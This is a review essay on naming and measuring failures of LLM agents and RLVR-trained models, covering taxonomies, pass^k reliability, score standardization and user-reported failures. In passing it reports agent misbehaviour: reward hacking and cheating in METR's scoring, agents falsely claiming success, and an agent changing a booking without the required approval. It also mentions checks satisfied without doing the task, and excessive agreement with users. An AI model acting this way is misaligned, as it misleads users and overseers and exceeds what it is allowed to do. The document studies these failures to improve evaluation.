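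One agent failed at tool use by entering "gold", a customer loyalty tier, where a tool expected a customer's ID number. Others searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", which the database stored as "VortexLabs", and reported that the shop did not carry it. The researchers class this as a failure of adaptability because stronger models noticed the odd result and tried another search. Weaker models mostly failed at the first two levels and stronger ones at the last two.

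Developers could train agents in the shop with reinforcement learning, but Ritchie and colleagues only tested finished models in it. Their levels therefore describe where an agent fails without explaining how the failure developed. By those levels, Hao and colleagues' model would look like a beginner at tool use after GRPO, although it could still handle single-step tasks in another call format.

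Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tried to combine existing lists. They collected more than sixty named categories from 27 papers and merged them into six clusters:

- errors in calling tools
- errors in planning
- decline over long tasks
- poor coordination between agents
- safety and security failures
- faulty measurement

They describe this as a narrative synthesis, which is less formal than a systematic review. None of their five search areas covers training, so they have no separate cluster for changes in a policy during RLVR.

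Merging categories can lose information that a developer needs. Albayaydh and colleagues put made-up function names and incorrect numbers of function calls in one category, because both concern the choice of tool. But inventing a tool is a different fault from calling a real one too many times, and a penalty for each call would address only the second.

They argue that the clusters are sound partly because separate teams had arrived at similar divisions. One of their examples is doubtful. They match MAST's categories to their clusters on coordination and measurement, but MAST's checking failures involve agents not checking their own work, while the measurement cluster concerns whether benchmark scores are valid. Both involve verification, but an agent can skip its checks even when the benchmark is valid.

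### A list built from papers and bug reports

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, label each failure by its type (from a list of 65), the stage of work at which it arose, the ability involved, and whether the agent, its surroundings or both caused it. For example, the agent caused a tool call to fail if it invented an argument, while the surroundings caused the failure if the request was valid but the service was down.

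The researchers built the first version from 397 failures in the research literature, then revised it against 1,196 failures from GitHub. In early trials, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because annotators treated borderline cases differently. The team then rewrote its rules. When a second person later labelled 150 GitHub failures and 80 from the literature, agreement with the original labels ranged from 0.61 to 0.79 across the four kinds of label. For the type of failure, it was 0.65 on GitHub and 0.72 on the literature.

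A language model's agreement with the first annotator's GitHub labels was 0.81, higher than the second annotator's. Model suggestions had helped propose the candidate labels, which could have raised the model's agreement with the first annotator, so the higher score does not show that the model was more accurate.

Unlike the other lists, this one has a stage for conditions that an agent inherits from its model and training. This first stage contains 30.2% of the failures from the literature but only 6.0% of those from GitHub. The labelling rules could account for some of this difference. Under these rules, a failure belongs to the stage where the fault originated if there is evidence of its origin, and otherwise to the stage where the fault first appeared. Bug reports seldom include earlier versions of the model, so damage from training would usually count as an execution failure. The GitHub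 search also ended in August 2025, before researchers had introduced many of the names for training failures.

Li and colleagues compared their types with MAST's and found that 63% of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no MAST equivalent. This is unsurprising, because MAST concerns teams of agents and many of the reports involve a single agent or a broken service. Matching lists of types is also uncertain. When they examined 50 of the failures individually, they judged that MAST could not describe 39 of them, compared with 33 when matching by type. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50.

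### How much a broad label hides

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, measured how many different errors one broad label can cover. Their system turns benchmark tasks into new tests and has a language model explain each failed attempt. It then tries to reproduce the error in "sibling" tasks, which keep the suspected trigger but change details such as the data or file format, before grouping failures with similar explanations and describing each group.

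The researchers sorted the same 961 failures twice, once into eight fixed categories and once into groups of their own. The 264 failures in the "incomplete" category were spread across 163 of those groups. Some agents planned a tool call but never made it, while others kept researching until the run ended and never created the required file. These faults need different remedies, but the "incomplete" category does not distinguish them.

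However, the 163 groups are not 163 established causes. Each contains only 1.6 of the incomplete failures on average, and the number of groups depends on how similar the researchers require the members to be. When they removed one limit on loosely connected groups, 505 groups became 23, one of which held 650 failures. With a very strict grouping limit, only 38 of 665 groups contained more than one failure.

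The broader groups were less accurate. Huang and colleagues withheld some failures, matched them to the finished descriptions, and had a language model check each match. The model confirmed 91.8% of the matches with the limit in place and 78.0% without it. Two human annotators who reviewed 30 failures accepted, on average, 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83% of similar descriptions taken from other groups.

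An accurate description can still concern a one-off. Of 119 explanations that the researchers tested on sibling tasks:

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Error recurred in at least two thirds of the siblings | 20 |
| Error recurred in fewer | 26 |
| Error never recurred | 48 |
| Too few siblings to judge | 25 |

Very broad labels combine separate faults, while very narrow ones can describe events that happened only by chance. A developer can use both kinds of label by counting broad outcomes at every checkpoint and reading a sample of the attempts behind them. Suppose 20% of attempts are incomplete both before and after training. Before training, 18% of attempts run out of time and 2% stop before making a planned call. Afterwards, 5% run out of time and 15% stop early. A developer who counted only incomplete attempts would miss that the main fault had changed from running out of time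 to stopping early.

Huang and colleagues tested finished agents, so their results do not show how such faults develop. Their failure counts also can't be compared directly between models. GLM-5 had failures in 35 groups and its successor, GLM-5.2, in six, but the system searched each model separately for failures instead of giving both the same tests.

### What the ICML workshop asked for

The ICML workshop aimed to make failures easier to compare. Its first website, FMAI (2026), called for researchers to turn "vague failure anecdotes" into material others can reproduce and measure. The later site, FAGEN's *Failure Modes in Agentic AI* (2026), calls for four kinds of contribution.

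The workshop welcomes operational definitions, which specify what one must observe before using a name, and reproducible triggers, the smallest set-ups that make an agent fail in the same way each time. It also welcomes diagnoses based on the full record of an attempt, since an early mistake may do visible damage only many steps later. Other welcome contributions are fixes with their drawbacks stated, such as reduced speed or lost ability, and careful negative results.

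An operational definition of structural collapse might set the share of turns that must lack a valid call. The trigger would be a small model, a reward and a set of tasks that together reliably produce the breakdown. The diagnosis would show when stray markers first appeared, and researchers would test a fix by checking whether the agent could still use a different call format. Hao and colleagues supply much of this, including evidence that their supervised fix made the agent worse in another format.

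Advani's paper studies agents that claim success after failing. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists it as accepted, based on the author's report. The study meets the first demand fairly well, because its definition of false success can be checked against the environment and its word-pattern classifier is a diagnostic. But it does not isolate a trigger, and detecting a false claim does not stop the agent from making it.

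The workshop doesn't publish formal proceedings, and authors can still publish their papers elsewhere. It can encourage common definitions but has no obvious way to settle them.

### A working table of names

The table below lists what gets worse separately from the sign that reveals it. The fourth column gives a work that uses the name in this sense, although some of the terms are older than the work cited. The last column lists other names for the same failure, or names for one easily confused with it.

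| Name | What gets worse | Observable sign | Example of this usage | Overlapping names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The link between reward and goal | Reward rises while a sounder check stays flat or falls | Helff and colleagues | Shortcut, exploit, verifier gaming |
| Training collapse | Reward | A sharp, lasting fall | Deng and colleagues | Death spiral, peak-then-collapse |
| Lazy likelihood displacement | The probability of correct responses | That probability falls or barely rises after updates | Deng and colleagues | Training–inference mismatch, which can look the same |
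| Entropy collapse | Exploration | Entropy falls while reward stalls | Tai and colleagues | Low-entropy collapse, policy contraction |
| Void turn | A single turn | No complete tool call and no final answer | Xue and colleagues | Incomplete, malformed call |
| Structural collapse | Output format | Calls stop parsing, though another format may still work | Hao and colleagues | Tool misuse, tool-use failure |
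| Echo Trap | Variety of reasoning | The same phrases recur across attempts | *RAGEN* | Low-entropy collapse, repetition loop |
| Template collapse | The link between reasoning and task | Reasoning is hard to match to its own prompt | *RAGEN-2* | Reasoning collapse, policy contraction |
| Prior collapse | Variety before reinforcement learning | Low entropy and generic reasoning from the start | Qian and colleagues | Entropy collapse |
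| Diversity collapse | The range of solutions | pass@k falls at large k while pass@1 holds or rises | Chen, Zheng and colleagues | Sharpening, shrinking reasoning boundary |
| False success | The accuracy of the agent's report | The agent reports success and the environment shows failure | Advani | Bluffing, silent failure |

Several rows can describe the same run. For example, an agent in structural collapse produces void turns, and its reward then collapses because it can no longer act. These names refer to different stages of the same failure, so a researcher who reports only "collapse" leaves out the order of events.

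### Whether to fix the names now

Shared names make results easier to combine. The before-and-after comparison of cooperating agents was possible because MAST already had fixed definitions and a fixed judging prompt. If each team writes its own list of failures, "coordination errors" may fall in one paper and rise in another only because the definitions differ.

But a standard adopted too early can preserve a mistake. Li and colleagues' first definitions produced poor agreement, and the team needed further rounds to find where the boundaries were unclear. *RAGEN* introduced the Echo Trap in 2025. If developers had agreed then to diagnose bad reasoning by low entropy, they would have missed template collapse, which *RAGEN-2* described a year later.

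A fixed list also encourages researchers to fit new failures into old categories. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a group of forecasting agents that drifted toward a middle estimate. This failure did not match any single MAST entry cleanly, so the paper assigned it to the nearest one. High agreement between annotators would not reveal this problem, because two people can agree every time that an attempt is "incomplete" even if the label combines a dozen unrelated faults.

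The evidence supports standardizing names for observable signs before names for causes. Researchers can agree on how to count unparseable calls or false reports of success while disagreeing about what produces them. "Lazy likelihood displacement" can then refer to a measured fall in probability, whether or not researchers accept Deng and colleagues' explanation. Published logs would also let others apply new definitions to old failures. The dataset released with *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* contains more than 1,600 labelled logs of finished systems. A comparable collection for training failures would need attempts from many checkpoints of the same run.

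## Why is capability measured better than failure?

Researchers usually measure an agent's capability as the share of tasks it completes, and these scores have risen quickly. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* reports results on ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of 507 business tasks such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, released in April 2026, succeeded in 33% of its attempts, and a successor of the same size, released in August, succeeded in 52%.

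Those two scores don't show whether the newer model repeats itself less, writes fewer malformed calls or makes fewer false claims of success. Hugging Face's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 14% of IT operations tasks. Its score would be the same whether it failed because it forgot the context, invented a command or never stopped.

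Capability is therefore measured more often and in a more comparable way than failure. It is not always measured accurately.

### When capability scores strain

METR's time horizon is a widely used measure of capability. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The value depends on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as successes rather than failures raises it, and the highest value is about 24 times the lowest. Cheating is a failure, and uncertainty about how to score it makes the estimate of capability uncertain too.

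Scores can also diverge without any cheating. In one small experiment, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote 500 responses to grade-school mathematics problems, and three programs called answer extractors searched each response for the answer. Accuracy was 38% with the extractor that accepted the right number anywhere in the text, 27% with the one that took the last number, and 9% with the one that read only a number inside the requested answer tags. A language model acting as judge estimated the true accuracy at 28%.

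With differences that large, the same training run can look like a success or a failure depending on the extractor. When the reward used the most lenient extractor, accuracy rose from 38% to 50% as measured by that extractor, and from 26% to 34% when the last number was taken as the answer. But the share of responses with answer tags fell from 39% to 6%. The strict extractor, which requires those tags, could therefore have credited at most 6% of responses, compared with about 9% before training.

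In another run, the reward was based on the last number in the model's response. Accuracy rose from 27% to 33% when the model sampled its answers and they were scored by their last number, but fell from 46% to 32% when the model always chose its most probable token and the judge scored the answers. The experiment shows that changing how accuracy is measured can reverse the conclusion, but it is poor evidence about which reward trains best, because each run used one random seed and the judge scored only 50 problems.

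### How reported scores hold up

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* looks for the same problem in published results. The researchers tested seven RLVR-trained models under fixed settings, averaging 32 single attempts at each problem, and compared the scores with those the developers reported. The table shows eight of their 14 comparisons, with scores in percent.

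| Model | Mathematics test | Reported | Standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| Nemotron-Research 1.5B | Minerva | 48.0 | 39.3 |
| STILL-3 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| Polaris 7B | AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 66.5 |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 43.1 | 38.5 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | AIME 2024 | 78.6 | 77.3 |
| DAPO 32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Nemotron-Research 1.5B | AMC 2023 | 79.3 | 85.7 |

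Across all 14 comparisons, the standardized score was lower in eight and higher in six, with an average drop of 2.2 points. The researchers estimate that the random seed and sampling settings alone can move an AIME score by three to five points. Several of the differences may therefore be noise, but Open-RS3's drop of almost 16 points is too large to be explained that way.

The paper concludes that several widely cited gains shrink or disappear under matched conditions. This comparison supports a narrower claim, because it covers only the trained models' scores, not their improvement over the base models. If the base model's score fell by as much as the trained model's, the gain from training would be unchanged.

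A model can also score well because it saw the test during its original training. To check for this, the researchers showed models the first 80% of each problem and had them continue the text. Two Qwen2.5 models and a Qwen3 model reached the correct answer on 58% to 60% of problems from MATH-500, an older set, but did so on only 0% to 3% of problems from AIME 2025, which was new. A Llama model reached the correct answer on 3% of MATH-500 problems and 0% of AIME 2025 problems.

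These results suggest that the Qwen models had memorized many of the older problems. But a strong model can sometimes guess the end of a problem and solve it, AIME problems are harder than most of MATH-500, and the Llama model was much smaller than the Qwen models. The researchers therefore measured how closely each continuation matched the missing words, and ran a control on factual questions, where the Qwen models had no consistent advantage. The control makes it unlikely that the Qwen models were better at completing text in general, but it doesn't rule out that they were better at guessing in mathematics.

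### The RLVR tax

The paper uses the term "RLVR tax" for side effects that can accompany higher scores. A model may decline fewer questions, state its confidence less accurately or follow instructions less well. Its longer reasoning may also expose private information or make the model easier to manipulate.

The researchers gave factual questions to pairs of models and compared accuracy on the questions both attempted, so that a model would not score higher just by answering more questions.

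| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruction-tuned | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.59 |
| Same size, supervised training on reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.64 |
| Same size, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.32 |

The 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning answered almost everything but was no more accurate on the shared questions. DeepSeek-R1 also answered more questions than DeepSeek-V3, but it was more accurate and better calibrated. Supervised training on reasoning reduced abstention nearly as much as reinforcement learning did, so the cause may be training on long reasoning in general. The researchers say the tax is neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR.

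They propose a minimum standard for claims that RLVR improved a model:

- Give the base and trained models the same number of attempts and the same settings, plot accuracy against the number of attempts, and use at least three seeds.
- Report calibration, abstention and accuracy on shared questions. If a language model judges the answers, rescore them with differently worded instructions.
- Check for memorized test problems, and include at least one test set that shows no sign of them.

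This standard would have exposed most of the problems above, but the researchers based it on mathematics, code and question answering, and warn that their findings may not carry over to agents. The standard doesn't require developers to count broken tool calls or to report how often an agent succeeds on every attempt at the same task.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A business that lets an agent issue refunds without review needs it to work on every attempt. The measure for this is pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

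$$\text{pass}^k = p^k$$

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, since $0.9^8$ is about 0.43. Its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, pass@8, is almost 100%.

An average success rate over many tasks is not enough to calculate pass^k. Suppose one agent always solves a third of its tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a one-in-three chance of solving each task. Both average 33%, but over three attempts the first has a pass^3 of 33% and the second 4%.

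*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) measured this difference with ThinkingBox, the software that runs the 507 tasks. A language model plays the customer or employee, and the agent answers and calls tools that change a database. Afterwards, a program compares the database with the correct final state, so the agent can reach that state through any sequence of actions. For 30 of the tasks, a language model also checks that the final message has a required property. Each agent attempts every task 20 times, starting each time from a fresh copy of the database.

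The table combines their results with counts from Microsoft's later post.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed at least once, of 507 | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 51.7% | 453 | 38 |
| Qwen3.8 27B after GRPO | 60.8% | 446 | 107 |

With 20 tries, Kimi-K3 could solve 75 more tasks than Claude Opus 5, but Opus 5 solved more than three times as many tasks without ever failing. Models can also rank differently by average success than by the number of tasks they pass every time. GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3%, seven points below the older GPT-5.4, but it passed 231 tasks every time, compared with 128 for GPT-5.4.

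Some of the inconsistency may come from the simulated user, whose wording changes between attempts. The score also depends on how researchers calculate pass^k. For Kimi-K3, the paper reports a pass^20 of 17.6%, while the 68 tasks in the post amount to 13.4%. Different calculations could explain this gap. A task with 19 successes in 20 attempts scores zero if researchers count only perfect records, but 36% if they estimate $p$ as 0.95 and raise it to the 20th power. Microsoft advises developers to state which method they used.

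The last two rows of the table show how RLVR changed one agent. The researchers trained the Qwen model on 187 other tasks, using the database check as the reward. The number of tasks it passed every time rose from 38 to 107, while the number it passed at least once fell by seven. In one benchmark task, a traveller wants a cheaper room, but company policy requires a manager's approval for the change. Before training, the agent changed the booking without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. Afterwards, it left the booking unchanged in all 20, though it missed a required tag in one.

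Microsoft describes the result as more repeatable but no broader, which fits the idea that RLVR sharpens what a model can already do. But the drop of seven tasks is small and comes from one training run. The training and test tasks also shared software and style, so the gain in reliability may be smaller on other kinds of tasks.

### Why the same agent succeeds and fails

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) asks what separates a model's successes from its failures on the same task. The data come from the Toolathlon benchmark, where 22 models each attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times. Of the model–task pairs with three complete runs, 12.5% always succeeded, 65.0% always failed and 22.5% had mixed results.

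Three runs are too few to identify all the unreliable pairs. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has a 73% chance of passing all three, and one that succeeds 10% of the time has the same chance of failing all three.

For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out runs from the family of the model being scored. Lee then gave each run an overlap score, the number of tools in both the list and the run divided by the number in either. If the list has four tools and a run uses three of them plus one other, the score is 3/5. A model's successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than its failed runs on the same task.

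The difference was not statistically clear in the first half of the runs and grew towards the end. After an unusual tool call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. Lee concludes that small random departures accumulate until the agent fails.

The comparison rules out differences between models and between tasks, but it is less certain whether unusual tool calls cause failure or result from an earlier mistake. An agent that has misread a file, for example, may then turn to unusual tools, and those calls would also appear late and in clusters. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved feature of a run could cause both the unusual calls and the failure, and proposes an experiment that would change the agent's path partway through.

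Lee also estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest overlap, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This estimate comes from a calculation that assumes the restarted runs would choose tools as well as successful ones do, not from an experiment with restarts.

### Failures that look finished

Pass^k counts failures without describing them. Describing them is harder, partly because a failed attempt can look like a successful one. In an example from Microsoft, an agent told a traveller that it had added a request for a quiet room, but the request field in the booking was still empty.

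In ThinkingBox, twelve models failed 79,853 of 121,680 attempts. In 67% of those failures, the agent had changed something in the database, its last tool call returned no explicit error, and its final message suggested that the work was done. A reviewer who relied on those signs would have missed these failures. The database check caught them because it tested for the result itself.

The check can also miss a failure. In 477 of the 507 tasks, it doesn't cover what the agent tells the user, so an agent that makes the right change but misreports it still passes.

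Even when the check correctly detects a failure, the failure still has to be sorted into a useful category. Li and colleagues used four categories, but one of them, tool usage, contained 79.9% of failures on average and 97.0% for GPT-6 Astra. This category covers failures to recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an empty search. Success rates in the same study ranged from about 5% to 67%, so they distinguished the models more clearly than this category did.

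More detailed labels take more work. *AgentRx* (2026), a dataset for diagnosing agents, contains 115 failed attempts annotated by hand. Labelling all of ThinkingBox's failures by hand would take more than 13,000 hours at ten minutes each.

Language models are faster but sometimes raise too many false alarms. Li and colleagues had two models check 19,390 messages from the simulated user for invented or contradictory facts. The models flagged 6.3% of the messages. Two people then reviewed 60 flagged messages and 60 that had passed. Both agreed with every pass, but one confirmed only 32 of the flags and the other only 30.

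The true rate could therefore be about half the reported one. It could also be higher than reported, because even with 60 correct passes, the models could statistically have missed up to 6% of the remaining messages. Rare failures are hard to count because a small error rate on the many clean cases can affect the total more than all the correctly flagged ones.

### What users encounter and what researchers study

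Users can notice failures that no benchmark measures. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect or want, and left out cases where it lacked the ability. A language model found such failures in 4,367 posts. The researchers sorted the failures into 23 categories, which they call the MANDATE taxonomy.

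The most common category was unbounded or idle execution, in which the agent keeps running without making progress. It made up 15.4% of the reported failures. One user described an agent that apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. In 1.9% of the reported failures, the agent satisfied a check without doing what the user wanted, which is close to reward hacking.

People post about what annoys or surprises them, so these shares don't show how often each failure happens. Mittal and colleagues therefore surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios for five of the categories and said whether the same thing had happened to them. Of the 17 people who rated idle execution, 11 had experienced it. Excessive agreement with the user was more common (15 of 17), and exposure of private information was the rarest (1 of 14). These figures are rough because the groups were so small.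 The rate of idle execution among such users could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 83%.

The researchers then judged how mature the research on each category was. They first tried counting papers but found that a large number of scattered papers doesn't make a research community. Instead, they searched for seven signs of one:

- a heavily cited founding work
- a survey
- a named benchmark, dataset or leaderboard
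- a method of detection or repair that at least two independent groups had reused
- a workshop
- a tutorial
- a conference track or special issue

They found 214 examples and labelled each with one of three settings: research that predated language models, tests of language models without a user's expectations at stake, or studies of agents acting for a user. They set each category's level by the most relevant setting among its examples. To count as established, a category also needed at least two of the last three signs in the list.

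Research was established for only three of the 23 failure categories, including exposure of private information. Research on idle execution showed one of the seven signs of maturity, a line of three papers on repairs, but none of them studied agents working for a user. Across the categories, research tended to be less mature on failures that more users had experienced (rank correlation −0.46).

That correlation doesn't show that researchers chose the wrong problems. A leak of private data can do great harm even if it is rare, and Mittal and colleagues say research should not set priorities by frequency alone. Users also reported less experience with failures that are hard to notice, so some failures may be more common than the survey suggests.

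The method may also understate research on idle execution. The researchers found no established name for it, only terms such as "semantic livelock" and "agent loops", so a search can easily miss relevant work. Du and colleagues, for example, counted coding attempts that ran out of budget while the agent repeated itself, but this was one measurement in a larger study of training. Such work is useful even though it has produced no benchmark or workshop.

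Even the definition of idleness depends on the task. Microsoft notes that an agent waiting for concert tickets to go on sale should watch the page and do nothing until it changes. Current agents tend to refresh the page constantly or give up. A monitor that counted every quiet period as a failure would penalize the correct behaviour.

### Cheap checks and costly diagnoses

The best-supported explanation for the gap is that scoring success takes less work than diagnosing failure. Once a developer has written a check, a program can apply it to millions of attempts. Writing the check can take a lot of work, as with ThinkingBox, where people inspected each of the 507 tasks. But developers can reuse the check on every new model, while a new model may fail in ways that need new labels.

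Researchers may have studied success more than failure because it is easier to measure, but this is less certain. Mittal and colleagues suggest that attention may follow what is easy to evaluate, and only 20 of their 214 examples concern agents acting for a user, the hardest setting to evaluate. This fits their suggestion, but the number could also be low because such agents are too new for much research to exist.

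Cost is a weaker explanation for the lack of repeated tests. All 10,140 attempts cost about $800 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $3,200 for Claude Opus 5, based on Microsoft's price estimates. Running every task once would therefore cost about $40 to $160. These figures exclude the simulated user, the judge and the infrastructure, and longer tasks would cost more. Still, many organizations could afford 20 attempts at each task of this length.

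Repeating a training run is expensive. The ThinkingBox run used 24 high-end graphics processors and scheduled 7,200 attempts over 50 updates, not counting those that replaced groups whose attempts all had the same outcome. To learn how often training collapses, a researcher would have to repeat the whole run with different seeds. The expense is probably one reason many reports of training failure are based on a single run, but this is an inference, because researchers seldom give their reasons.

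### Private logs, small models and changing harnesses

Leading AI companies publish scores for their finished models but seldom publish complete training logs. Outsiders can therefore test what a model can do, but they usually can't see how its failures developed. This limits public research because diagnosing a failure can require a record of the model's attempts during training, as it did for Du and colleagues' collapsed run. Outsiders can only guess whether the companies measure failure better in private. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment across training steps, so at least one company has relevant data, but outsiders can't compare it with other companies' data.

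The published mechanisms come mostly from studies of small models. The studies of the Echo Trap, structural collapse and lazy likelihood displacement all used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Only the smaller of the two *Arctic-SWE* models forgot tasks it had mastered, so researchers should not assume that the same failures occur at every size. The largest models may still have these failures, and they may also have others that small models fail too early to reach.

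Changes in the harness may also affect measures of failure more than measures of success. If a harness starts repairing malformed calls, the count of malformed calls falls even though the model is the same. A check of the final database still measures the same thing, even if the agent's score changes. The parsing tests in *Arctic-SWE* show that this problem occurs in practice, and the project's weak baselines show that it can also affect comparisons between training methods.

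No study has measured whether failure counts vary more than success rates when the same agent moves between harnesses, so that part of the explanation is also conjecture. Microsoft avoids one version of the problem by using the same code to interpret the model's output in training and evaluation. If the interpretations differed, the same output could lead to different behaviour in each, and the test score would not measure the behaviour that was rewarded in training.
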